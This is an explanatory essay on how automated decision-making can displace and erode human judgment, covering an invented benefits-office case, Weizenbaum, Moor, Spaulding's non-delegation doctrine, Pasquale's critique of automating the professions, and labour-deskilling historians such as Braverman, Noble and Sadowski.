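# Automated decisions and the loss of human judgment

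## The argument and where it comes from

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people or actions, or to produce the scores or recommendations those decisions are based on. Welfare offices use it to check claims, hospitals to read scans, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. One objection, which goes back at least to the 1960s, is that people who hand a decision to a machine, or merely take its advice, can lose the ability to make that decision themselves, and that the institutions around them stop providing what they would need to make it. This objection applies even if the software is accurate.

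An invented case shows how this might happen. A benefits officer decides whether claimants who have missed two appointments should lose a month's payment. Under the rule, they lose it unless they had a good reason, but no list of good reasons exists, so she phones them. Most have no excuse and lose the money. A few were nursing a parent or lived on a bus route that the council had just cut, so she lets them keep the payment and records why. She is exercising judgment, which means deciding a particular case by weighing facts and values that no fixed rule settles, and being able to give reasons for the decision.

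Her department then buys a tool that scores each file by the estimated chance that the claimant had no good reason, and prints "suspend" beside any score above 70. She still makes her calls and signs the decision. At this stage the tool is decision support, meaning software that informs a decision a person formally makes. The office also has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can stop, the tool's recommendation. A year later the managers notice that she agrees with the score nine times in ten, and they allot five minutes to a file, which is too short for a telephone call. Officers must now explain to a supervisor any departure from the score, but not agreement with it. Some years later, half the staff have joined since the tool arrived and have never decided a case unaided.

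The officer still formally makes the decision, but much of it has moved to the tool. This is displacement, the transfer of a decision, or part of one, from a person's judgment to a machine. Here it happened without any rule giving the machine authority. The managers caused it by removing conditions for judgment, the things a person needs in order to judge: practice, time, information, authority to depart from the recommendation, and answerability for the outcome. Taking away her time also took away information, because she had found out about the bus route through a telephone call. The displacement doesn't make the tool a bad one, and the tool may well wrongly suspend fewer people than she did.

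### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some decisions need judgment, because no fixed rule settles them.
2. Judgment depends on practice and on certain other conditions: time, information, authority and answerability.
3. Delegating a decision to a machine removes the practice and the other conditions, even where a person stays formally in charge.
4. What people lose in this way is something they need, or something valuable in itself.

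The conclusion is that people should keep some decisions, or some part of them, but how much they should keep does not follow from the four premises alone. One person could accept all four and ask only that the benefits office bring back the telephone calls, while another could conclude that no machine should have any part in a decision to stop a person's income.

Critics rarely reject every step of the argument. Many accept that judgment needs practice but dispute how many decisions require it, since much of what looks like weighing may be prediction, which means estimating the odds correctly. The premise about delegation is a factual claim that is easy to overstate. The department could have bought the tool without changing the calls, so the example shows at most that delegation makes it tempting to remove the conditions for judgment.

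The last premise can rest on either of two quite different kinds of reason for caring. People may need the skill because somebody has to catch the machine's mistakes, deal with claimants whose circumstances are new to the software, and run the office when the system fails. That reason weakens as machines become more reliable. Alternatively, a claimant may be owed a hearing from someone who can be moved by what she says, or judging may be part of a good working life. Greater accuracy does not weaken these reasons, but they are harder to defend to someone who just wants the right answer.

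### Four claims that need different evidence

The premise about delegation also covers four separate claims, which arguments on the subject often fail to distinguish. In the benefits office, all four might be true, or only one.

The officer who used to telephone claimants may have become worse at deciding without the score. This would be deskilling, which happens when a person or an occupation loses a skill because the work no longer exercises it. To show it, researchers have to test experienced people without the tool, once before they start using it and again some months later, preferably alongside a similar group who never had it. Results gathered while the tool is running cannot show whether skill has declined, because a less skilled officer with a good tool may still make better decisions than before.

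Never-skilling occurs when newcomers fail to acquire a skill because a machine did the work they would have learned it from. Testing for it requires comparing trainees who learned with the tool to trainees who learned without it, with both groups later handling the same cases unaided. A before-and-after test doesn't work because newcomers have no existing skill to lose. The evidence is slow to collect, since the skill may take years to develop even without the tool.

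Deference occurs while the tool is in use. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, and it can affect an officer with twenty years' experience on the first day of using the tool. Experimenters can test for it by planting wrong recommendations among the right ones, leaving the contrary evidence in plain view, and comparing the results with those of people who decide the same files without advice. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of automation bias, because a careful officer will usually agree with a tool that is usually right.

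The claim that organisations remove the conditions for judging is about managers, so a laboratory is a poor place to test it. The evidence is in staffing plans, minutes per file, the rules on overriding a score, and what happened to people who overrode one. It is hard to show that the software caused the change, because a department short of money might have ended the telephone calls without it. An investigator therefore needs to compare offices that bought the tool with similar offices that never did.

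The distinction between these claims matters when choosing a remedy. Regular practice without the score might restore a rusty officer's skill, but it would not help a skilled officer who has five minutes to decide and is under pressure from a supervisor. Evidence that an officer approved a wrong score also doesn't establish whether she trusted the machine too much, no longer knew how to check it, or had no time to try.

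### Joseph Weizenbaum

The argument comes mainly from *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *The Limits of Computation*, an article on his thought, he worked at General Electric in the 1950s on a system that automated cheque processing for the Bank of America, which until then had processed cheques by hand.

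In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. The program scanned each sentence for keywords and applied stored rules to take the sentence apart and build a reply. Keywords were ranked, with "everybody" above "I", so a complaint about everybody could draw the response "Who in particular are you thinking of". The program did not understand what people typed, and Weizenbaum published a description of how it worked. He was startled by how quickly people still became emotionally involved with it.

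Weizenbaum soon drew a lesson from ELIZA about decisions. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a study of why he built the program, quotes an early passage in which he observed that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output. He was already worried about deference. The "ultimately responsible human interpreter" had to keep judging whether to believe the output, and ELIZA had shown how easily a machine creates an illusion of understanding. In 1972 he complained that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'", which left people with no basis for challenging it. By 1976 he was describing systems that had been introduced to help people analyze and decide, but that their users no longer understood and could not do without. He did not claim in any of these remarks that anyone had lost a skill.

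The book's central distinction is between deciding and choosing. Instrumental reason, Weizenbaum wrote, can make decisions, "but there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". The Social Science Research Council's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary that shares the book's title, explains deciding as a computational activity that a person can ultimately program, and choosing as the product of judgment, which draws on emotions and other things besides numbers. The terms are awkward because in ordinary speech judges decide cases. In Weizenbaum's sense, a judge who reads a sentence off a table is deciding, while one who asks whether that sentence is just for this defendant is choosing. His subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, names the change he feared. He found it in government as well as in computing, and quoted the political philosopher Hannah Arendt on policymakers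 who "did not judge; they calculated".

Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might even be correct. He objected to the grounds for them, which would "always and necessarily" be ones that no person ought to accept. On the same page he wrote that nobody yet had any means of making computers wise, and so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" suggests that a wiser machine might be given such tasks, which is hard to reconcile with "always and necessarily".

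### Early replies

Ian Angus admired Weizenbaum's book but thought it had a central gap. In *Wisdom and Machines*, his review for a journal of political theory, Angus (1979) objected that Weizenbaum had concentrated on calculation and its defects without giving any positive account of the judgment that was supposed to be better. If judgment only means thinking from within a familiar human context, it is difficult to explain how anyone criticises that context or carries an idea from one field into another. The objection is fair. Defining judgment as weighing facts and values and giving reasons partly answers it, but the more fully judgment is defined, the easier it becomes to ask whether a machine could do it too.

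Weizenbaum had compared computer decisions to sophisticated coin-flipping. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) replied by separating two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it is just selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card. In the broad sense, it includes investigating and evaluating the options. Moor thought Arthur Samuel's checkers program made decisions in the broad sense, because it looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights as it played. He also distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many people may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the power, and delegating that power means delegating control.

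Moor treated a machine's competence at making decisions as an empirical question, and the evidence depends on the kind of decision. Some decisions have clear standards. A long enough record of bets on horses shows how good a bettor is, whatever reasons he gives. Other decisions, like a professor's grades, have fuzzy standards. Nobody can simply count the correct grades, so the justifications matter much more. Weizenbaum's examples, the judge and the psychiatrist, are of this second kind. Moor thought that a machine could in principle show competence here too, and pointed to MYCIN, a program of more than 200 rules that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. He argued that a computer is not incompetent to decide about infections just because it never has one, and that Weizenbaum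 had confused an outsider's lack of information with a lack of competence.

Moor concluded that people should treat computer decision-making as an instrument and use it wherever it serves their values better. He rejected even the rule that humans must always be able to override the machine. He argued that if computers drove cars far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people took over, there would be a strong moral case for preventing people from taking over. He reserved only the choice of basic goals and values for humans. He also thought people had a continuing responsibility to ask what a computer is competent to do and how that competence has been shown, and he expected economic pressure to discourage them from asking.

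This is a strong answer to the claim that machines can never decide acceptably, but a weaker one to the argument about lost judgment, because it assumes there will be competent human judges. The experts who marked MYCIN's recommendations had learned medicine without it. Where standards are unclear, Moor's test requires someone who can tell a good justification from one that only sounds good, and if the premise about delegation is right, such people may become scarce.

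Lawyers have since reopened the dispute as a question of rights. The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible grounds for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) reports that he proposes a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Cox (2026) calls the two camps humanists and machinists, and argues that humanists who base their case on explanation face a difficulty because human judges sometimes do not know what they ought to do. The machinists challenge the last premise of the argument. If people are owed only a better decision, the loss of human judgment matters only to the extent that it makes decisions worse.

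### The handbook and its authors

The recent version of the argument framed in terms of displacement and conditions comes from Spaulding's *Is Human Judgment Necessary?* (2020), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. Spaulding argues that even systems meant to enhance human judgment displace it in subtle ways. He defends a doctrine of non-delegation, which holds that certain decisions may not be handed to machines, however well the machines perform.

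The book's editors were Markus Dubber, a law professor who directed the Centre for Ethics at the University of Toronto, Frank Pasquale, then at the University of Maryland, and Sunit Das, of Toronto's medical faculty. In their *Editors' Preface*, Dubber, Pasquale and Das (2019) describe the chapters as "freestanding essays" and promise to set the ethics of AI in its legal, social and professional context. They list the distinction between prediction and judgment among the book's topics without taking a side, so editing the book did not commit them to Spaulding's view. The collection covers 44 subjects in nearly 900 pages and includes a chapter titled "The Case for Ethical AI in the Military".

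Dubber argued at the launch for wide public debate about AI. He told Zulak (2020), in *Centre for Ethics's Markus Dubber launches the 'Oxford Handbook'*, that nobody needs a degree to think about right and wrong, and that "it's up to each one of us to decide what role AI" should play. Someone who welcomes automated decisions could make the same argument.

Pasquale has defended human decision-making in his own work, and the social theorist Jathan Sadowski has written separately on technology and skill. Their joint 2015 paper, *The spectrum of control*, instead offers a theory of the "smart city", a city that its governments and contractors fill with networked sensors. Their two examples are biometric surveillance and automated policing, and they object to the power that such systems give governments and companies over residents. Spaulding takes up a different question, whether the officials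 who run the systems are losing the ability to judge.

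## Spaulding and Pasquale: some decisions should stay with people

Norman Spaulding, a law professor at Stanford, and Frank Pasquale both want people to keep making some decisions. Spaulding asks what happens to judgment once software comes into use, while Pasquale looks at what people who want to automate the professions have misunderstood about professional work.

### Spaulding's doctrine of non-delegation

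Spaulding argues that designing an AI system always takes human judgment, but that some of the most consequential judgments end up "submerged in the formal rigor of algorithmic syntax". The cutoff of 70 in the benefits office would be an example. Whoever chose it also chose how many blameless claimants the department was willing to suspend to catch the rest. People could reasonably argue about whether that is fair, but the officer sees only a number on a screen.

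Users of newer tools can hide judgments in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) considered whether judges and lawyers could use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to interpret a constitution. They found that the models' answers were highly sensitive to the wording of the question and to counterarguments. A judge who consults a model therefore still makes interpretive choices, but she makes some of them in the wording of her prompt, where the losing party is unlikely to look.

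Spaulding claims only that machines now perform functions that used to require human judgment. He leaves open whether they "make" judgments in any deep sense, so Moor's argument that a program can investigate and evaluate its options doesn't refute his claim. A checkers program might evaluate positions better than its owner does, but an owner who relies on it would still get less practice at checkers.

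Spaulding extends the claim to decision support. If he is right, a person left in charge of a decision may no longer be the one making it.

He also argues that AI changes the "epistemological terrain" of fields such as law, meaning what people there can know and how they come to know it. For example, a research tool might list precedents by how often courts have followed them. A lawyer with an unusual argument might then find little support near the top of the list and drop the argument. The judge would never hear it, so she would be choosing from a narrower range of arguments even if she had never used the tool herself.

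Spaulding uses these claims to support his doctrine of non-delegation, which he justifies on ethical, political and legal grounds. Its purpose is to preserve the conditions of human judgment "in appropriate domains of social and legal action". Such a rule could restrict even a tool that made no mistakes, so it goes much further than requiring software to be tested before use. But much depends on which domains count as "appropriate". Spam filters hide and displace human judgment as much as sentencing tools do, yet few people want to sort their own spam to keep exercising their judgment. The doctrine therefore needs another criterion for choosing which decisions to protect, such as how much the person affected stands to lose.

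Lawyers already have a narrower rule of this kind. Law360 Canada's *AI use by tribunals and judges* predicts that the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate", will become more important when courts review administrative decisions made by AI. If a legislature has given a tribunal the power to decide claims, the tribunal may not pass that power on to someone else, and a court could apply the same reasoning to software without finding that the software made a mistake. But the maxim is about who holds authority, so a legislature could remove the objection by authorising the software itself, which would leave the conditions for judgment no better protected than before.

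Non-delegation can also cover stages of a job instead of whole decisions. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone*, a paper on AI-assisted expert work, proposes "Non-Delegable Junctures", stages where people set the standards of quality and which stay with people however capable the software becomes. Its example is qualitative content analysis, in which researchers sort passages of text into categories. People would still select the background knowledge, refine the categories, and check interpretations with other people. This looks more workable than closing a whole field to machines, but it leaves open what happens to beginners, who may need to sort many passages themselves before they can tell a good category from a bad one.

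### Pasquale on professional work

Pasquale's *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019) is about doctors and teachers. He accepts that software can help them, for example by warning a doctor about drugs that interact badly, but he objects to substitutive automation, in which software replaces the professional. He thinks its supporters rely on two mistaken ideas about professional work, reductionism and functionalism.

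Reductionism is the view that a profession is a set of jobs, a job is a set of tasks, and a task consists of observing, processing information and acting. On this view, a medical appointment consists of recording symptoms, matching them to a treatment and writing a prescription. Pasquale finds the idea in the work of Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, who thought that most doctors, most of the time, were matching symptoms to the best treatment rather than exercising judgment. If so, software that can do each task can replace the doctor. Pasquale replies that professional judgment is holistic, so the tasks can't be separated this neatly. A doctor whose patient has stopped sleeping has to decide whether to ask about pain, drinking or his marriage, so she is already exercising judgment while she records symptoms.

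Functionalists judge a program only by its results. In their view, a program that gets students into jobs or patients back to work is as good as a teacher or therapist, however it does so. Pasquale thinks this approach belongs in biology, where the parts of an organism work together to keep it stable. But schools prepare students for work, citizenship and enjoying art, and these goals compete for time. Someone has to decide what a teacher's function is before anyone can test whether a program performs it. The philosopher John Tasioulas defends a similar position about AI ethics in general, arguing for a plurality of values and for attention to the procedures people adopt as well as the outcomes.

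The essay's most useful evidence is about clinical practice guidelines, which tell doctors how to treat common conditions. Physicians' groups began developing them in the 1960s, and congestive heart failure alone now has at least five. Once lawyers started citing guidelines in malpractice cases, doctors who usually worked for the defence wrote broad ones that accepted many kinds of treatment, and doctors who usually worked for plaintiffs wrote strict ones. Someone therefore has to choose which guideline a program follows, which supports the claim that software contains hidden value judgments. The evidence reflects less well on the professions, since some of the disagreement seems to have followed the doctors' interests. Pasquale himself notes that American doctors routinely perform unnecessary procedures.

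Pasquale also addresses studies in which simple models beat experts. Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT had collected several in a 2017 book, including one in which a six-variable model predicted US Supreme Court rulings better than 83 legal experts. Pasquale complains that they didn't indicate how many studies existed or whether anyone had repeated the results, information that a systematic review could provide. He adds that the algorithms and data come from experts in the first place. People use professional judgment to gather and clean the data and to choose the examples from which the software learns.

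This shows that the software depends on experts, but not that experts should keep deciding cases. A student can learn everything from a teacher and still become better than the teacher. The argument is stronger as a warning about the future. Diseases and treatments change, and somebody has to recognise and record what is new. If software has replaced the doctors who would have done this, it will keep learning from old cases.

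### What a survival score leaves out

Pasquale gives the example of a patient with advanced heart failure and a faulty aortic valve. Open-heart surgery offers a 10 percent chance of living eleven more months. Without it, the patient will probably die within three months. Pasquale doesn't specify what happens to the other 90 percent of surgical patients. If they die during the operation or soon after, and a patient who refuses surgery lives for three months, a program's recommendation depends on how its designers measure success.

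| Measure of success | Surgery | No surgery | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average survival | 1.1 months | 3 months | No surgery |
| Chance of being alive after two months | 10% | about 100% | No surgery |
| Chance of being alive after six months | 10% | about 0% | Surgery |

The medical facts are the same in every row. A patient whose first grandchild is due in five months might take the one chance in ten, while another might prefer to spend her remaining time at home. Neither is wrong about the odds. If the designers chose average survival as the measure, they ruled out the first patient's choice before she came in.

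Pasquale calls this choice "computationally intractable", by which he means that no calculation can supply the goal. Computer scientists normally use the phrase for problems that would take too long to compute, and this arithmetic takes seconds. He asks when refusing the operation would become the obvious decision, and suggests a 5 percent chance of nine months or a 2 percent chance of five months. He would never choose surgery at those odds, but he accepts that other patients might.

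Pasquale thinks the patient needs to talk over what she wants with her doctors, her family and perhaps a minister or a counsellor. Many people in her position would find out what they wanted only by having that conversation. The program could ask her what she wants and calculate from her answer, but that would work only if she already knew.

Pasquale also argues that such choices come up in ordinary appointments, where they are hard to foresee. A small daily dose of aspirin can prevent heart attacks but may cause stomach bleeding. A doctor could prescribe it to everyone above a certain cardiac risk score, but she would still have to decide which score to use, whether to count possible protection against strokes, and which studies to believe. If software took over the routine appointments, no doctor would be there when one turned out not to be routine. Pasquale gives examples of this but does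 not measure how often it happens. A program that could recognise difficult cases and pass them to a doctor would meet much of the objection, but he denies that an algorithm can identify them in advance.

Scores can also change how professionals behave. Surgeons whose rating depends on how many patients are alive thirty days after an operation may turn away the sickest patients, or keep a dying one on a ventilator until day thirty-one. Pasquale would keep performance measures but give professionals a say in designing them. In the mid-2000s, doctors in New York and Connecticut sued insurers who were rating them on "cost-effectiveness", which often meant how profitable their practices were for the insurer. The settlements required the insurers to explain their calculations and let doctors contest the scores. The doctors knew the work well enough to see what was wrong with the measure and had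 the standing to challenge it, which may be Pasquale's best practical argument for keeping people with that knowledge and standing.

### Answerability in law

Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, applies the argument to lawyers. He distinguishes substitutive automation, which replaces a person, from complementary automation, which helps a person do the work. A search engine complements a lawyer, while TurboTax, which turns American tax law into a series of questions, replaces one for many people. Pasquale does not object to getting a fishing licence from a chatbot, and he observes that even enthusiasts for legal automation do not want robots handing down prison sentences. Most of the difficult cases fall between these two examples.

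For those, he proposes that a decision is legitimate only if a responsible person expresses the reasons for it in language. He imagines a red-light camera that issues a fine nobody can appeal and takes the money straight from the driver's bank account. No official's bias can affect the fine, but people still decided what the camera would count as an offence. Responsibility has moved from judges and regulators to programmers, who are harder to find and don't have to explain themselves to the driver. The old ideal of "a rule of law, not of men" therefore needs to be paired with "a rule of persons, not machines", in which particular people must answer for what the software decides.

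Pasquale insists on language because lawmakers often need the ambiguity that programmers try to eliminate from code. The benefits rule spared claimants who had a "good reason" for missing appointments, without listing the reasons. A programmer who had to list them would probably not have thought of the cancelled bus route.

He concedes that automation looks most attractive where people are doing badly now. Many people with juvenile records are entitled to have them sealed but cannot afford a lawyer to arrange it, and an app called ExpungeMaryland automates much of the process. They do not give up a lawyer's careful judgment by using the app, because they had no lawyer.

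### The four laws

Pasquale turned these ideas into rules in his book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020). The title refers to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose laws told robots not to harm people. According to Chappe, in *A World Ruled by Persons, Not Machines*, a review of the book, Pasquale's laws are instead for the people who build the robots. Squitieri, in *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, another review, lists them. Robots and AI systems should:

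1. complement professionals instead of taking their place;
2. not pass themselves off as human;
3. not fuel arms races in which each side can gain only at another's expense;
4. always indicate who created, controls and owns them.

The first law does the most to keep decisions with people. Squitieri explains that Pasquale uses "profession" broadly enough to include many unionised workers as well as doctors and lawyers. Professionals have a say in how their work is organised, and in return they have a duty to advance the common good. Pasquale wants them to be present where the public comes into contact with AI, so that they can report errors, make sure the data are good and soften the system's effects. For example, a teacher might notice that unseasonably warm weather has made her class restless and move the afternoon's multiplication lesson, whereas a program would go ahead with it.

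Pasquale also prefers many independent decision-makers to one central system, which he thinks would create a "mental monoculture". If one doctor has a mistaken idea about a disease, colleagues who treat it differently may notice that their patients do better. If every hospital uses the same program, they all make the same mistake, and there may be no other treatment to compare results with. For this argument to work, doctors must sometimes disagree for good reasons, but the average doctor need not be better than the program.

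The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman applied the first law to radiology in *Humanizing Automation*, his 2021 review for *Issues in Science and Technology*. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, had said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because software would outperform them within five years. Shneiderman answered that radiologists do much more than look for tumours when they assess an illness and suggest treatment, and that better tools would make them more effective.

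Spaulding's argument raises a problem for the first law. The benefits office complied with it because the tool replaced none of the officers, but much of their judgment still moved to the tool. Professionals keep their jobs when a tool complements them, but they can keep using their judgment only if they still have the time, information and authority to do so.

### The Susskinds' challenge

Richard and Daniel Susskind think defenders of the professions have misidentified what people need from professionals. In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), they argue that professional services are mostly unaffordable, hard to scrutinise, and worse than they could be. People go to professionals because they lack expertise, and the Susskinds see no reason why that expertise has to come from a person. In *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?*, Delacroix (2018) quotes what she regards as their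 central claim: "Our primary need is only for a reliable outcome."

On this view, Pasquale's holism could be a way of making professional privilege sound respectable. A group that earns high fees has an interest in saying that its work is too subtle for anyone else to do or to measure. Pasquale knows the argument, and cites both market-minded critics of licensing and left-wing critics who see professions as elites controlling access to knowledge. Defenders of human judgment also tend to compare machines with professionals at their best, but a tired doctor with seven minutes per patient may not integrate facts and values at all. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, similarly finds the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's account of judgment highly idealized.

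Delacroix replies that professionals do more than sell expertise. A climber may trust a mountain guide with her life, but someone accused of murder or diagnosed with a grave illness is vulnerable in another way. Other people start to define him by the accusation or the diagnosis, and he can lose the sense that he has any say in who he is. A lawyer or doctor who treats him as a case to process makes this worse and, in Delacroix's view, threatens his standing as a moral equal. She concludes that designers should build systems that help professionals meet their responsibility to people who are vulnerable in this way. This is a serious answer, but it explains why professionals should behave well more than it shows that they do. Delacroix accepts that they can deepen the vulnerability as well as ease it. The argument also applies much less to a simple will or an insurance claim.

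Pasquale answers the charge of privilege more directly in a 2020 interview, Pasquale and Vaheesan's *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*. He agrees that a teacher who opposed educational AI just to keep her salary would have a bad argument. But he would extend the professions' advantages to other workers rather than weaken the professions, so that nurses had the job security of professors, and cleaners and farm workers had a say in the technology they use. He had already conceded in the essay on professional judgment that professionals sometimes abuse the public's trust and that the state must regulate them. On cost, he suggested public financing to give everyone access to good services.

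That would help people who cannot pay, but it would not give judges more time. The legal scholar Tim Wu told the Los Angeles Review of Books that there are too many disputes for human judges to decide them all in a reasoned way, and that the legal system already relies on shortcuts such as plea agreements and private arbitration. He expected software to take on some of this work, but he thought replacing judges entirely was far-fetched and undesirable. The Susskinds' case is strongest for disputes that people would otherwise decide hurriedly or not at all.

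### Claims that predate large language models

Pasquale wrote these works before large language models were widely used, and some of his claims depended on what software could not yet do. In the 2020 interview he said that "no robot or AI is anywhere near the competence of the median teacher". In his essay on professional judgment he worried about educational software that accepts only stereotyped answers, and about wellness programs that ask people to rate their marriages from 1 to 10. A language model can respond to a student's own words or discuss a marriage at length. His contrast between rigid code and flexible legal language has weakened too. In *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) reports that judges and legislators now acknowledge using AI to draft opinions and shape statutes.

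Pasquale's criticism of reductionism is also somewhat weaker now. He was describing designers who divide a job into small tasks and automate each one, but the developers of a general-purpose language model don't have to list a doctor's tasks before it can discuss a case. His criticism of functionalism doesn't depend on how a system is built, because people who want to replace a professional with it still have to decide what counts as success.

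If we assume that the machine works, any remaining objections must be to something other than error. Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new country where human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask it how it would rule on anything they are thinking of doing, and its answer will always match its later decision. Kieffaber tells readers to accept the premise and asks whether the country is a utopia or a dystopia.

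Some of Pasquale's objections pass this test. He imagines locking students in a room with a program until they have mastered it, and says schools shouldn't prefer this to ordinary teaching even if it produced better test results. His demand for a responsible person also passes. Judge.AI could explain every ruling fluently, but it would not be a person whom the citizens could hold to account. Avery calls the remaining difficulty the "hard" problem of whether law that machines make or substantially shape can be as legitimate as law that people make. He distinguishes it from problems such as accuracy and transparency, which people can at least imagine solving. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, takes a similar view of construction disputes, even where both sides have agreed to let an AI system decide. He argues that adjudication is "a human practice of responsible judgment",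 so the issue isn't current technical weakness.

Better software does not weaken these objections, but they are claims about values, so no test of a machine could prove them. Someone who thinks that courts exist to produce correct and predictable rulings could understand all of them and still want to live in Kieffaber's country. Pasquale also limited his conclusion to "presently plausible" plans to replace doctors and teachers, which he wrote would require a corrosive reductionism. It is unclear what he would say about a plan that became plausible later.

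### Who would enforce the laws

Reviewers who liked Pasquale's book asked how his laws would take effect. Shneiderman wanted to know which agencies would act, and with what deadlines and penalties. Squitieri points out that Pasquale expects professional associations to adopt much of the programme voluntarily. An association that did so would raise its members' labour costs while competitors remained free to use cheaper machines, so Pasquale's laws would need to be legally binding. Squitieri finds little detail on who would make them binding, beyond a leaning towards federal regulators. He thinks this leaning conflicts with the book's warning against concentrating professional judgment in a few algorithms, because it risks concentrating the power to regulate that judgment in one government. Squitieri would leave room for the American states to try different rules.

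Pasquale has a partial answer in liability law. Chappe reports that Pasquale would apply strict liability when AI replaces human workers, so developers would pay for harm even if nobody had been negligent. Companies would then have a reason not to remove experts too early, and injured people could enforce the rule by suing, without waiting for an agency to act. The fourth law would help them identify whom to sue.

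It is hard to decide when a system has replaced someone. If strict liability applies only to replacement, a hospital or a software company can reduce its risk by keeping a doctor to approve whatever the program recommends. The program would officially complement her, but she might have two minutes for each case and no practical way to disagree. She would also be the obvious person to blame when something went wrong.

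## Deskilling at work and in moral life

A hospital that gives a doctor two minutes to approve each automated recommendation saves most of the cost of her time and makes her easier to replace. Spaulding and Pasquale mostly write as if people who automate professional work have overlooked or misunderstood what judgment needs. Critics of industrial management have long suspected that employers understand this quite well and sometimes prefer workers without judgment. Moral philosophers later borrowed the critics' term "deskilling" to ask whether people who stop making hard decisions also lose part of their character.

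### Braverman on planning and execution

Harry Braverman made the best-known argument about employers in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He had worked as a coppersmith before he became a publisher, and he was puzzled that people said modern work required more and more education but also described it as increasingly mindless.

His explanation starts from the fact that an employer buys a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work. How much work the employer gets for the money depends on who controls the job, and in a nineteenth-century machine shop that was often the machinist. Working from a drawing of the part, the machinist decided how to clamp the metal, which cuts to make first and how fast to run the machine. If the job took six hours, his manager rarely knew enough to say that it could have taken four.

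The American engineer Frederick Taylor, who founded "scientific management", wanted managers to have the knowledge that workers had of their jobs. He wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop". As Braverman reconstructs the method, managers study the work, write down what the workers know, and move the planning into a separate office. The office then sends each worker instructions for each task and the time allowed for it. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution.

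Dividing the work also makes it cheaper, as the mathematician Charles Babbage pointed out in 1832. Suppose a job takes eight hours. Two of them need a machinist at $40 an hour, and a labourer at $15 an hour could do the other six. The job costs $320 if the machinist does all of it and $170 if the two divide it. The labourer sees only the easy part, so he is unlikely to learn the rest.

Braverman thought machines extended this system, because workers can depart less easily from a sequence engineers built into the equipment than from written instructions. He found the same pattern in offices, where managers broke clerical work into simple steps. The benefits office, where officers apply a cutoff someone else chose, would be a recent example.

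On this account, an occupation can lose a skill without any worker forgetting it. The old machinists keep their skill until they retire, and the firm replaces them with people who never had it. The knowledge remains in the planning office, along with the authority to decide how the work is done.

### Noble's machine tools

*Forces of Production* (1984), by the historian David Noble, describes a case in which the managers had a choice of machines, which answers the possible defense that they simply adopted the best ones available. After the Second World War, American engineers found two ways to automate machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts.

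In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded his movements on tape, and the machine could then repeat them. In numerical control, a programmer calculated the cutting tool's path from the drawing and put it on tape as numbers, so no machinist had to make the part first. General Electric built a record-playback system in the 1940s. Researchers at MIT developed numerical control with money from the US Air Force, and it became the industry's standard method.

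Noble argued that cost and performance don't fully explain this outcome. Every record-playback tape depended on a machinist's skill, so the machinist kept some control over speeds, cuts and output. Numerical control moved that control to the office, and Noble found managers and engineers who valued it for that reason.

One good technical objection is that the air force wanted aircraft parts with complex curved surfaces, which even an excellent machinist could not cut accurately by hand, so there was no good performance to record. This explains the air force's choice, but it is less convincing for the many simpler parts that other industries made. The managers also didn't get everything they hoped for. Noble found that shops still relied on machinists to notice a worn tool or a mistake in the program. When computers later replaced tape, operators could edit programs at the machine. Some firms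 let them, while others kept the programming in the office.

Noble's history covers only one technology, so it can't show what most managers want, but it suggests that one way to find out is to look at the designs they turned down. Some decision software resembles record-playback because it learns from experienced people's decisions. But benefits officers would probably not choose which of their decisions went into the data, and the department could stop consulting them once it had the model.

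### Sadowski on whom machines serve

Jathan Sadowski, in *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025), applies this way of thinking to digital technology. He wants people to understand how machines work, as a mechanic does, and to know whom they serve and when to take them apart, as a Luddite does. Sadowski told Hendrix (2025), in *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism*, that the original Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery two centuries ago, were skilled artisans who chose their targets. They broke machines whose owners were notorious for underpaying workers or making the work dangerous, and spared identical machines owned by others. Textile workers had used some of this equipment for more than a hundred years.

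He also thinks that technology companies have intentionally "de-skilled" the public. His example is John Deere, which uses legal restrictions and digital locks to keep farmers from repairing their own tractors. The farmers still know how to make the repairs but have lost the authority to do so, and their children may never learn how.

Sadowski thinks investors in AI hope for a "perpetual value machine" that would produce profits without any workers. Forelle (2026), reviewing his book in *Jathan Sadowski, The Mechanic and the Luddite*, reports his reply that nearly every promise of automation depends on people working behind the scenes. In a 2018 essay, Sadowski had called this hidden reliance on people "Potemkin AI", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

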